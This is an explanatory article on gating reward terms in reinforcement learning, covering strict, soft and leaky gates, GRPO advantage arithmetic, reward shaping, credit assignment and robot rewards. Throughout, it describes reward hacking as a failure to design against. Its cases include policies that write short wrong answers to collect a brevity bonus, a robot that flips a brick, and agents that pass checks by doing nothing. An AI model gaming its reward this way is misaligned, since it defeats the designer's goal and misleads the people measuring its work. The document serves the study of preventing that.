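# Strict and Soft Gating of Reward Terms in Reinforcement Learning

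## Reward terms and the ways one can depend on another

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. When the reward has several parts, the designer can gate one part so that the learner receives it only after satisfying another. A language model may receive a bonus for a short answer only if the answer is right, and a robot arm may receive points for raising a cup only once it holds the cup. Designers do this because a learner that can collect the parts separately often collects the easy ones and neglects the rest. The drawback is that a learner that rarely meets the condition has few chances to learn from the gated reward, and one that never meets it has none.

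### How a policy learns from reward

The thing under training is a *policy*, a rule that takes in the current situation (the *state*) and assigns a probability to each available *action*. For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a robot the state consists of sensor readings and the action is a set of motor commands. The environment answers actions with a *reward*, which is simply a number. One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and the *return* of a rollout adds up its rewards, usually counting later ones for less:

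return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many language model tasks are simpler, because the whole response receives a single score at the end.

*Policy-gradient* methods run the policy, collect rollouts and then adjust the policy's parameters to make the actions in high-return rollouts more likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes REINFORCE, one of the earliest of these methods, in which each update sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions and weights them by the return. Because the learner gets no examples of correct actions, it can only reinforce behaviour it has already tried, so whether rare behaviour gets reinforced matters a great deal in reward design.

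Policy updates weighted by raw returns are noisy, so most methods first subtract a *baseline* from the return, an estimate of the policy's usual return. The difference is the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Much of the language model work on gating uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice was to train a second model, often about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO dispenses with it. The policy produces a group of responses to the same prompt, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the advantage of response i is

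Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. In the basic version, every token in a response receives that response's advantage. Suppose four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would give exactly the same advantages, since the division removes the scale.

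The division has a side effect that bears on gates. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. A lone success in the group of four gets +1.73, whereas two successes out of four would get +1 each. When all four scores are equal, on the other hand, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing, which is a common result when a strict gate stays shut. (The standard deviation is then zero too, and the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, puts a small positive floor under it to avoid dividing by zero.)

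### Four ways to combine two terms

A *reward term* is one component of the reward, such as correctness, length or format. Two terms are enough to define every design. Let p be the score on the *prerequisite term*, g the score on the *gated term*, and w the weight on the gated term.

An **additive reward** has no gate at all:

R = p + w·g

When a brevity bonus is added to a correctness reward, a short answer gets the bonus whether it is right or wrong. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, describes summing the reward terms and passing the total to GRPO as the usual practice.

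A gate inserts a multiplier m(p), which depends on how well the rollout did on the prerequisite:

R = p + w·m(p)·g

The remaining three designs differ only in the shape of m.

A **strict gate** has a threshold t:

m(p) = 1 if p ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A strict gate on a brevity bonus denies the bonus to any wrong answer, however short. *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) uses a strict gate to reward good mathematical reasoning. A response with a wrong final answer scores 0, however good its reasoning. A response with a right one scores 0.6 plus a bonus of up to 0.4, which depends on a quality mark from a second language model used as a judge. The bonus reaches its full 0.4 at a mark of 4, so a right answer with a mark of 2 scores 0.8.

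A **soft gate** has a multiplier that rises continuously with the prerequisite score. The simplest is

m(p) = p

for a score between 0 and 1. A program that passes six of its ten tests then earns 60% of its brevity bonus. Another common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

m(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − t)/κ))

The gate is half open at t, and κ sets the width of the transition. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) uses this curve for a spacecraft that must catch a tumbling piece of debris, with closeness to the target in place of p. At a distance κ inside the threshold the gate is 73% open, and at 3κ outside it is about 5% open. As κ shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches a strict gate.

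A **leaky gate** keeps a floor ε, somewhere between 0 and 1, under the multiplier:

m(p) = ε + (1 − ε)·m₀(p)

where m₀ is any strict or soft multiplier. With ε = 0.1, a wrong answer earns a tenth of the brevity bonus and a right one earns all of it.

A sigmoid never reaches zero, but a gate still counts as soft here, rather than leaky, if its multiplier fades to almost nothing as the prerequisite fails. A designer can create a large leak by accident. If the prerequisite score runs from 0 to 1 and the multiplier is a plain sigmoid of that score, centred on zero, the multiplier is still 0.5 when the prerequisite fails completely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, describes a gate that avoids this leak. Its prerequisite is F1, a correctness score that gives partial credit, and its multiplier is F1 times the sigmoid of F1 (a function known as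 SiLU or Swish). The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. It never reaches 1, but a larger w makes up for that.

Some designs multiply two scores outright and never mention a gate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, shorten responses with a reward of R·S, where R is the task reward and S is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the response gets longer. Since

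R·S = R + R·(S − 1)

this is a soft gate after all: the task reward in full, plus a length penalty of S − 1 under the multiplier R. As Li and colleagues show, when the task reward can only be 0 or 1, the product gives exactly the same rewards as a strict gate on that penalty. So the choice between strict and soft means something only where the prerequisite gives partial credit.

The gated term in that example is a penalty, which creates a risk that a bonus does not, because a rollout that fails the prerequisite also avoids the penalty. If a right answer adds 1 and excess length subtracts 1.2, a long right answer scores −0.2 while a wrong one scores 0, and training will favour the wrong one. The factor S avoids this problem because it is always positive, so a right answer always keeps some of its reward.

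Papers use these words loosely, especially "soft gate". In an ablation (a comparison in which researchers remove or alter one part of a design), Tu and colleagues call one variant "Soft Gate" even though it allows a positive reward for a wrong answer, which makes it leaky by the definitions above. Li and colleagues use "soft" for their product, which agrees with the definition here. The soft gate in *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) acts on the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the old policy's, not on reward terms, and so controls how much a sample counts in the update. The spacecraft design applies its proximity gate to both the reward and the arm commands. Gating the commands limits what the policy can do, whatever the reward, by preventing the arms from reaching out from far away. "Hard gate" usually means a strict gate. From here on, *strict*, *soft* and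 *leaky* refer only to the shape of m(p) in the formulas above, whatever name a paper gives its design.

### Gates and curricula

A *reward curriculum* also holds a term back, but it does so for a whole period of training. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, train robots on a task term and a behaviour term, such as low energy use, with the reward

R = (1 − w)·r_task + w·r_behaviour

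The weight w is 0 in the first phase and then rises to its target value. At any given moment it is the same for every rollout. A gate depends on each response's own score, so it can be open for one response and shut for another, even when both answer the same prompt and come from the same policy at the same training step. In robotics, the gate's multiplier can also change during a rollout. For example, as the spacecraft approaches the debris, the reward terms for capture turn on step by step.

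A curriculum can look like a gate when performance triggers it. In one version that Freitag and colleagues consider, the second phase begins once the average task reward over recent steps passes a threshold. This is still a curriculum because the average turns on the behaviour term for all rollouts at once, good or bad. Once the curriculum has finished, the reward is additive, so a rollout that fails the task can still receive the behaviour term, whereas a gate withholds it from failed rollouts throughout training.

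### Easy terms and hard terms

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the designer's goal. Gates mainly address the kind that arises when one term is much easier to satisfy than another, which can happen even when the scorer has no bugs. In an example from Freitag and colleagues, a robot with a bonus for saving energy can earn it by standing still. A language model with an additive bonus for brevity can earn it by writing almost nothing, even if the answer is wrong.

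Policy-gradient learning strongly favours such shortcuts. Early in training on a hard problem, most groups contain no right answer, so the correctness term is the same for every response and can't distinguish between them. The responses still differ in length, so those differences drive the update. Liu and colleagues argue that giving correctness a bigger weight is an unreliable remedy when the terms differ greatly in difficulty, because training may go on improving the easier one regardless. GRPO makes this worse when every answer in a group is wrong, because correctness drops out of the formula and dividing by the standard deviation scales up the remaining differences in length, however small their weight. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger for software agents that earn small rewards at each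 step (for a well-formed command, say) but rarely earn the reward for solving the whole problem.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues discuss making **the easy term conditional on the hard one**. For example, a response is rewarded for brevity only if its answer is right, or for tidy steps only if it solves the problem. The task itself doesn't link the two terms, since a wrong answer can be as short as a right one. The gate adds that link, so a failed attempt can no longer earn reward from the easy term.

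The opposite arrangement, in which **an easy prerequisite gates a hard term**, is at least as common. For example, a response may need a valid format before a right answer counts, or a robot may have to grasp an object before it earns reward for lifting it. The gate screens out successes that the designer does not trust, such as an object leaving the table because the arm knocked it upwards, or a right answer reached without the reasoning the designer asked for. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI agents, has a very easy prerequisite for tasks in which an agent must screen a set of orders. Some checks pass even if the agent does nothing, so the whole reward falls to zero when the agent has left every relevant record untouched.

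A single reward can make an easy term a prerequisite for a hard one, and the hard one a prerequisite for a bonus. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) describes such a reward for training language models to reason. A correct number is rewarded only if the response has the required layout of reasoning followed by answer. Correct responses can also receive a bonus if the update they would produce points in a similar direction to the update from an expert's solution. According to the paper, the bonus is limited to correct responses because a policy could otherwise learn to inflate this similarity without solving the problem.

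The two arrangements fail in different ways. When the prerequisite is easy, the gate tends to open early because the policy soon learns the format or the grasp. But if the designer also gives the easy term its own reward, that reward is unconditional, and a robot may learn to hold the cup without ever lifting it. The gate doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the reward for lifting.

A hard prerequisite protects the easy term but causes trouble during *cold start*, the early phase in which the policy almost never satisfies the prerequisite. *What Broke & Why* reports that the gate cures reward hacking but not cold start, and can bring cold start back on a hard enough task. The book's gate worked because F1 gave partial credit often enough to leave the gate open on a meaningful share of rollouts. When the prerequisite score is almost always near zero, the book recommends training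 on worked examples, adding partial credit, or using a curriculum before gating anything.

Whether a reward term is easy or hard depends on the current policy, so it can change during training. Grasping is easier than lifting, but an untrained robot arm may take a long time to grasp anything. Until it does, the lifting term provides no learning signal, just as a brevity bonus provides none to a policy that can't yet solve the problem.

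## A worked example of how gates change incentives and feedback

In this example, a language model faces hard mathematics problems and can either *attempt* them or *coast*. An attempt gives a right answer with probability p = 0.05 and, independently, a short response with probability q = 0.5. Coasting means writing a one-line guess that is always short and never right. A right answer is worth 1 and brevity is worth w = 0.5. The prerequisite, a right answer, is either met or not, so strict and soft gates give the same reward. Only the leak ε can vary, which is the fraction of the brevity bonus that a short wrong answer earns. (In the formulas above, p was the prerequisite score. Here it is the chance of success, which is the average of that score when the score is always 0 or 1.) The numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from them, not measured in a training run.

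An attempt earns 1 with probability p. With probability q it is also short, and then it earns the whole bonus if it is right and the leaked part if it is wrong. The average rewards are

attempting = p + w·q·[p + ε(1 − p)]

coasting = w·ε

| Design | Leak ε | Attempting | Coasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive reward | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Leaky gate | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Leaky gate | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
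| Strict gate | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Without a gate, coasting pays better by a wide margin. A strict gate reverses the order, and so, just barely, does a leak of 0.2. Setting the two averages equal gives p(1 + wq) = w·ε·[1 − q(1 − p)], so the break-even leak is

ε* = p(1 + wq) / (w·[1 − q(1 − p)])

Here that is 0.0625 / 0.2625, or about 0.24. Any larger leak makes coasting the better policy.

The break-even leak depends heavily on the policy's success rate. It is only about 0.05 at a success rate of 1% and about 0.45 at 10%. At 25% it reaches 1, so attempting earns at least as much reward even without the gate, under the additive reward. A leak that would be harmless late in training can therefore make attempting the worse choice at the start. Shrinking the bonus has the same weakness. Under the additive reward, attempting earns more only if w is below p/(1 − q), which is 0.1 here and 0.02 for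 a policy that succeeds 1% of the time. A strict gate on a bonus makes attempting the better choice for any w and any p above zero.

### Silent groups

Those averages describe what the policy would earn in the long run. The learner has only the rollouts it samples, and in a group of eight attempts all eight fail with probability 0.95⁸, about 66%. Under a strict gate every rollout in such a group scores 0, so the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. For a reward of 1 or 0 and a group of size G, they give the chance of silence as

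p^G + (1 − p)^G

where the first part covers groups in which every answer is right. A brevity bonus behind a strict gate keeps those all-right groups useful, because right answers still differ in length. Only the all-wrong groups fall silent.

Groups with no success become more common as the policy attempts the problem less often. If it makes an attempt in half of its rollouts, 82% of groups contain no success, and if it makes one in a tenth of them, 96% do. Larger groups help but require more rollouts per problem. When every rollout is an attempt, the share of groups with no success drops to 44% for groups of 16 and 19% for groups of 32.

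Bay and Yearick also show that groups with a success vary in how much they contribute. For right-or-wrong rewards, when k of a group's G responses succeed, the GRPO update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, times the difference between the average gradient directions of the right and wrong responses. The coefficient is largest when the group is evenly split. They calculate that a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time yields, in groups of eight, about 54% of the update it would yield in very large groups, and that reaching 95% of that update takes groups of 69. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

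Silent groups can make a sound run look broken. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026; cited above by its subtitle, *What Broke & Why*) describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics. The reward and loss were both zero on 70% of steps, and Verma had written the order to stop the run before finding that the model was learning steadily from the mixed groups. Verma recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, with separate figures for all-right and all-wrong groups, because the two need opposite changes in difficulty.

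*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several methods that try to avoid the waste. DAPO resamples until the rewards within each group differ, GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them, and RL-ZVP builds nonzero advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. DAPO and GRESO direct computation to better prompts, but they can't produce a success on a prompt that the policy never solves.

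### Why a small leak does not stay small

A leak seems an obvious cure for silence, because failed rollouts then score differently from one another. Suppose all eight rollouts fail under a leaky gate. Correctness adds 0 to each, so rollout i scores ε·w·gᵢ, where gᵢ is 1 for a short response and 0 for a long one. The group's mean is ε·w·mean(g) and its standard deviation is ε·w·std(g), which gives

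Aᵢ = (ε·w·gᵢ − ε·w·mean(g)) / (ε·w·std(g)) = (gᵢ − mean(g)) / std(g)

The leak and the weight both cancel out of the advantages. If four of the eight responses are short, the short ones get advantages of +1 and the long ones get −1, whether the leak is 1, 0.1 or 0.001. The advantages are zero only when the leak is exactly zero.

Keeping the leak below the break-even value of 0.24 therefore doesn't stop GRPO from favoring coasting. In a group of one coasting rollout and seven attempts, all seven attempts fail about 70% of the time. With a strict gate, every advantage in those all-failed groups is zero, and the coasting rollout's advantage is negative in the other groups, so it averages about −0.12 overall. With a leak of 1%, the coasting rollout's advantage averages about +0.93 in the all-failed groups, which raises its overall average to about +0.5. Training then pushes the policy towards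 coasting, even though the average reward is 0.005 for coasting and 0.065 for attempting.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation in another setting, where the main reward is for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. When all responses agree, the weight on the auxiliary reward drops out. In mixed groups it generally does not, because the main reward also contributes to the standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, shows how small the triggering difference can be. If seven of eight rewards are equal and one is higher by the smallest possible step, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, exactly as if a lone success stood among seven failures. (With the standard deviation used here, which divides by G and not by G − 1, the figures are 2.65 and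 −0.38.)

The small constant that keeps the denominator above zero can also damp very small differences. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses 0.0001, but in the example the leak would have to fall to about 0.04% before a constant of that size halved the advantages. DAPO's resampling does not help either, because it discards only groups with a standard deviation of zero, and any leak makes the standard deviation positive.

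A more direct remedy is to subtract the group mean and skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The advantage in an all-failed group is then ε·w·(gᵢ − mean(g)), the leak keeps its intended size, and the break-even calculation applies again. The evidence for skipping the division is mixed:

- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it, on open-ended tasks with graded scores.
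- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found gains in both quality and diversity when rewards were graded and noisy, and little effect when they were sparse and free of noise.
- In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the version without division matched the gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward.

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes each reward term separately within each group, adds the weighted results and then rescales the sum across the whole batch. The weight no longer cancels, because it is applied after the group normalization. The leak is part of the gated term, so it still cancels when every rollout in the group fails.

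Partial credit on the prerequisite is a safer way to create reward differences than a leak. Suppose a failed attempt scored 0.2 for sound working and coasting still scored 0. With a soft gate, m(p) = p, a failed attempt would earn 0.2 if long and 0.3 if short. In an all-failed group, GRPO would magnify those differences too, but they would favour attempting over coasting. However, partial credit makes the reward graded, and Verma warns that a graded reward gives a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

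### Penalties behind a gate

A designer could also encourage brevity with a penalty, subtracting w from each long response instead of adding w to each short one. In an additive reward this makes no difference, because

w·g = w − w·(1 − g)

and the two versions differ by a constant that every rollout receives. Behind a strict gate, only successful rollouts receive that constant. With the bonus, a right answer is worth 1.5 if short and 1 if long. With the penalty, it is worth 1 if short and 0.5 if long. A wrong answer is worth 0 either way, so it escapes the penalty.

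In the example, attempting is now worth p·[1 − w(1 − q)] = 0.0375 instead of 0.0625, which still beats coasting. Coasting becomes the better choice once w(1 − q) exceeds 1, which here means a penalty weight above 2. No bonus weight can make coasting better. Within a group, the penalty causes problems at lower weights. At w = 1, a long right answer scores 0, the same as the wrong ones, and if it is the only success, the group gives no learning signal. At w = 1.2, as in the earlier example, it scores below the wrong ones, and GRPO magnifies the difference, giving the one right answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones +0.38.

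With a leak, failed rollouts would incur part of the penalty, but coasting would still incur none because its rollouts are always short. At the original weight of 0.5, coasting becomes the better policy once the leak exceeds about 0.16, a lower limit than the 0.24 for a bonus.

Whether to gate a penalty also depends on its purpose. Gating a penalty for waste, such as excess length, does little damage as long as the penalty is smaller than the reward for success. A penalty for harm, such as deleting a user's files, should stay outside the gate, because otherwise an agent that deleted the files and failed the task would receive no penalty.

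### Rewards that wait for the outcome

In the example so far, all rewards arrive together at the end of the response. Robots and software agents can also earn rewards along the way, but a gate that depends on the final outcome delays these until the rollout ends, because its state is unknown before then. Sun and colleagues use such a gate for software agents, releasing step rewards only when the outcome reward reaches a threshold.

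Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and earns a reward of 0.1 for a useful search at step 5. If the reward arrives at step 50, its discounted value at step 5 is 0.1·γ⁴⁵, which is about 0.064 when γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 when γ = 0.95.

Setting γ to 1 removes this loss but leaves the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which actions earned a reward. A single reward at the end comes after the search but also after the 49 other steps, some of them useless. A trainer can avoid this problem by waiting for the outcome and then recording the 0.1 at step 5, where the agent earned it.

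Even then, the gate adds noise. Without it, the search earned 0.1 every time. If the rollout succeeds with probability p = 0.05 regardless of what happened at step 5, the search now earns 0.1 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.005, and the standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) ≈ 4.4 times the average. The learner therefore needs about 1,900 rollouts to estimate the average to within 10% (one standard error), compared with one rollout before.

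The gate makes credit assignment harder for methods that would otherwise have used the early rewards to judge individual steps. Ordinary GRPO training does not have this problem because, with or without a gate, it adds up a rollout's rewards and gives every token in the rollout the same advantage.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, NeurIPS 2019) analyses how delay affects the two standard ways of estimating how much future reward an action brings. *Temporal-difference* learning moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next step, so a late reward changes earlier estimates only gradually. The paper proves that the number of updates needed to correct a wrong estimate grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. *Monte Carlo* learning avoids this gradual process by averaging the complete returns of many rollouts, but each return includes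 all the reward that followed the action, whether or not it was related to the action. The number of states that a delayed reward affects can also grow exponentially with the delay.

### Paying early without changing the goal

Rewarding each sign of progress can give an agent early feedback, but the agent may learn to pursue those rewards for their own sake. In lecture slides on reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned reward for riding towards a goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

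Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of early payment that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states closer to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding these extras over a rollout from s₀ to s_T, with the usual discounting, gives

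[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so optimal and nearly optimal policies remain so.

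Suppose a state has potential 0.3 if the robot is holding a cup and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The robot gains 0.3 when it grasps the cup and loses 0.3 if it drops it. If the rollout ends while the robot is still holding the cup, the potential returns to 0 and the robot loses the 0.3 then. Holding the cup without lifting it therefore earns nothing overall, whereas a plain bonus for grasping would leave the robot 0.3 better off.

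*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, any addition that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Potential-based shaping suits rewards that are only guidance, such as a reward for grasping. A brevity bonus is meant to change which policy is best, because the designer actually wants brevity. Turning the bonus into a potential would cancel that effect, so it still needs a gate or a carefully chosen weight.

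The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Klassen notes in slides that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which the learner is still trying to discover, so designers use estimates. For a grid world in which the learner must collect numbered flags in order, the 1999 paper estimated the number of steps to the goal and scaled it by the share of flags still to collect. Such a potential rewards each completed stage without making any stage worth repeating.

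In outcome-level GRPO, potential-based shaping has no effect. All rollouts in a group begin from the same prompt, so their totals all shift by −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes the shift. A group whose rollouts all earn the same reward therefore still provides no learning signal. Shaping can help only if the training method credits individual steps.

### Moving the reward to the steps that earned it

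Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that potential-based shaping leaves the original reward delayed, so learning can remain exponentially slow. Their method, RUDDER, moves the reward itself. A recurrent neural network learns to predict a rollout's final return from the steps so far, and each step's reward is the change it causes in that prediction. If a key move raises the predicted return from 20 to 70, that move immediately receives a reward of 50. A correction at the end makes the rewards add up to the rollout's actual return.

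Redistribution keeps each rollout's total reward the same, so the optimal policies don't change, even if the network predicts badly. The ideal redistribution provably makes each step's expected reward equal to the rise in expected return from the previous state-action pair to the current one, and makes the expected future reward always zero. The learner then only has to average immediate rewards.

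This scheme keeps a strict gate's incentives when it is applied after the gate. In a rollout that later fails, a useful search would earn some reward when success begins to look more likely. The rollout would lose that reward when the prediction falls, so its total would still be zero.

*RUDDER* tests its method on three small tasks designed to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In the task aimed at reward shaping, the learner makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. The right pair gives an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other pair gives an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER learned this task much faster than three kinds of potential-based shaping, each tried with three potentials. The earlier version of the paper, *RUDDER* (2018), reports learning times averaged over 100 trials. As the delay rose from 10 to 50 steps, the average for Monte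 Carlo learning rose from about 10,900 episodes to 73,200, while RUDDER's stayed between roughly 3,100 and 4,200.

The advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games. Compared with a standard policy-gradient method, RUDDER had higher final scores on 29 games and lower ones on 23. The large gains came in four games selected for their long delays. In one of them, Bowling, about 200 frames separate an action from its reward, and the average score rose from 56 to 192. These results come from three random seeds per game. According to the paper, the network also takes extra time to train, struggles with extremely long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

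### Credit for single turns in language model agents

Language model agents face the same delay when they make dozens of tool calls before giving an answer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several ways to score individual turns, including using a second language model as a judge and inferring each turn's reward from outcomes alone.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores each tool call by how much closer it brings a search agent to a known answer. After each call, a frozen copy of the initial model computes how probable the correct answer is, given the transcript so far. The remaining gap, d, is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A call that changes the gap from d to d′ earns log(d/d′), so halving the gap earns log 2 and a redundant search earns about 0. These credits telescope, so padding the transcript with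 extra calls gains nothing. They are not strictly potential-based shaping, because the potential does not return to zero at the end, so an agent that gathers good evidence and then answers wrongly keeps the credit. The version used in training also averages credit over the next few calls, so a search gets some credit for the page it led to, but the credits no longer telescope exactly.

Tao and colleagues added these turn credits to the usual outcome advantage. Across four search benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0, compared with 29.5 under outcome-only GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1, compared with 32.5. In their ablations, putting too much weight on the turn credits erased most of the gain, and looking too many calls ahead lowered the score below plain GRPO's. Each ablation was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence. The method needs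 a short known answer, which many agent tasks lack.

*VETTA* (2026) instead trains one small network to estimate the value of both whole turns and single tokens. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it solved 84.9% of Sokoban puzzles with sparse rewards and 80.7% with dense rewards, so adding intermediate rewards does not always help.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage, Not Targeting* that singling out turns for credit is often a mistake. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks for an online shop, in which a program checks the final state of a database. To isolate the effect of credit, they gave every method the same batch of rollouts and compared the policies on held-out tasks after the first update. The untrained model scored 0.522 on their main measure. A pass-or-fail reward lowered this to 0.484, while a graded reward for partial progress in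 the database, shared equally by all turns, raised it to 0.563. Rounding the graded reward to three levels preserved nearly all the benefit. They conclude that the gain came from giving rollouts different rewards in groups where every rollout would otherwise have been scored as a failure.

Concentrating the same graded reward on the turns that made the progress lowered the score to 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave almost the same result, 0.513. In 98% of rollouts, all the progress the checker could detect came from one turn, the final change to the database, but success took five to eight tool calls, most of them lookups that change nothing. Rewarding only detectable progress didn't help because it left those lookups without credit, and the agent can't make the final change without them.

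The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tao and colleagues' measure gives credit for lookups, since a useful page makes the answer more predictable, and their outcome advantage still applies to every turn. Zhou and colleagues' comparison covers only one update, so it can't show where longer training would lead. If a gate holds step rewards until the end, their finding supports spreading the released reward over the whole rollout, unless the step scores can measure the preparatory work as well as the final action.

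## Robots that must finish one stage before the next pays

Sensors or a simulator can measure at every moment how far a robot's arm is from a cup and whether its gripper holds the cup, so a gate on the robot's reward rarely has to wait for the outcome. The gate can open as soon as the robot meets the condition and close again if the robot drops the cup. Designers still have to choose how abruptly the gate opens and how much more reward a later stage gives than an earlier one.

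### Early rewards for stacking and walking

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They designed rewards for progress through the subtasks, in addition to a reward for the finished stack.

The stacking task later became a common example of reward hacking. In the usual account, the arm was rewarded for the height of the brick's underside, so it flipped the brick over, which raised the underside without lifting the brick. If the height reward had applied only while the fingers held the brick, the arm would have earned nothing for an upturned brick on the table, though it could still have earned a little by tilting the brick in its grip.

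Popov and colleagues also started attempts from states along successful runs, which lets a policy practise the later stages before it can reach them unaided. With shaped rewards and a faster algorithm, the arm learned the whole task in under 10 million time steps. Starting from these states, it needed about 1 million.

The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies for comparing learning algorithms, dates from the same period and builds many of its rewards by multiplying scores between 0 and 1. At each step its two-legged walker earns

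R = stand × (5·move + 1) / 6

where *stand* measures how tall and upright the body is and *move* how close it comes to the target speed. Multiplying out gives (stand + 5·stand·move)/6. This is a soft gate with standing as the prerequisite, the multiplier m(p) = p and a weight of 5, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

| Behaviour | Stand | Move | Product | Additive, (stand + 5·move)/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
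| Standing still | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Upright, half the speed score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Upright at full speed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lunging in a deep crouch | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Sliding along the ground | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |

The two rewards are the same whenever the walker is fully upright. They differ for the crouch and the slide, which the additive version rewards more than walking properly at half speed.

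The reward for the suite's humanoid has a further factor for gentle use of its motors. This factor is a leaky multiplier that ranges only from 0.8 to 1, so a humanoid that runs every motor at full force loses at most a fifth of its reward.

### Catching a tumbling satellite

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues chain several gates in their reward for a spacecraft. The 150 kg servicing craft has two arms that end in flat disks. It must approach a tumbling cube 25 cm wide, press the disks against opposite faces, hold the cube by friction alone and bring it to rest. The policy receives noisy estimates of position and speed but not the cube's mass, which varies from 15 to 45 kg in training.

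The stages call for opposite behaviour. During the approach the base should move and the arms should stay still, whereas during the capture the base should stay still and the arms should move. The proximity gate, the sigmoid introduced earlier, handles the change. With d as the distance between the two bodies, it is

g_p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d̄ − d)/κ))

The threshold d̄ is about 0.55 m and the width κ is 0.03 m. The gate is practically shut at 0.95 m, the farthest starting distance, and 97% open at 0.45 m, the stand-off distance at which the base should stop. Placing the threshold 10 cm beyond the stand-off distance gives the arms time to line up with the turning faces before the base arrives.

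Most terms convert an error x into a score with a Gaussian kernel,

exp(−‖x‖²/σ²)

which is 1 for no error, 0.37 for an error of σ and 0.02 for an error of 2σ. The full reward adds these terms:

| What earns the reward | Weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Base at the stand-off distance | 5 | none |
| Arms held in their starting position | 5 | 1 − g_p |
| Disks following the target's faces | 10 | g_p |
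| Disks centred on the faces | 2 | g_p |
| Firm, centred contact | 5 | g_p |
| Target not drifting; target not rotating | 5 each | g_c·g_p |
| Base not drifting; base not rotating | 5 each | g_p |
| Smooth commands to arms, thrusters and torque | 3, 2, 2 | none |

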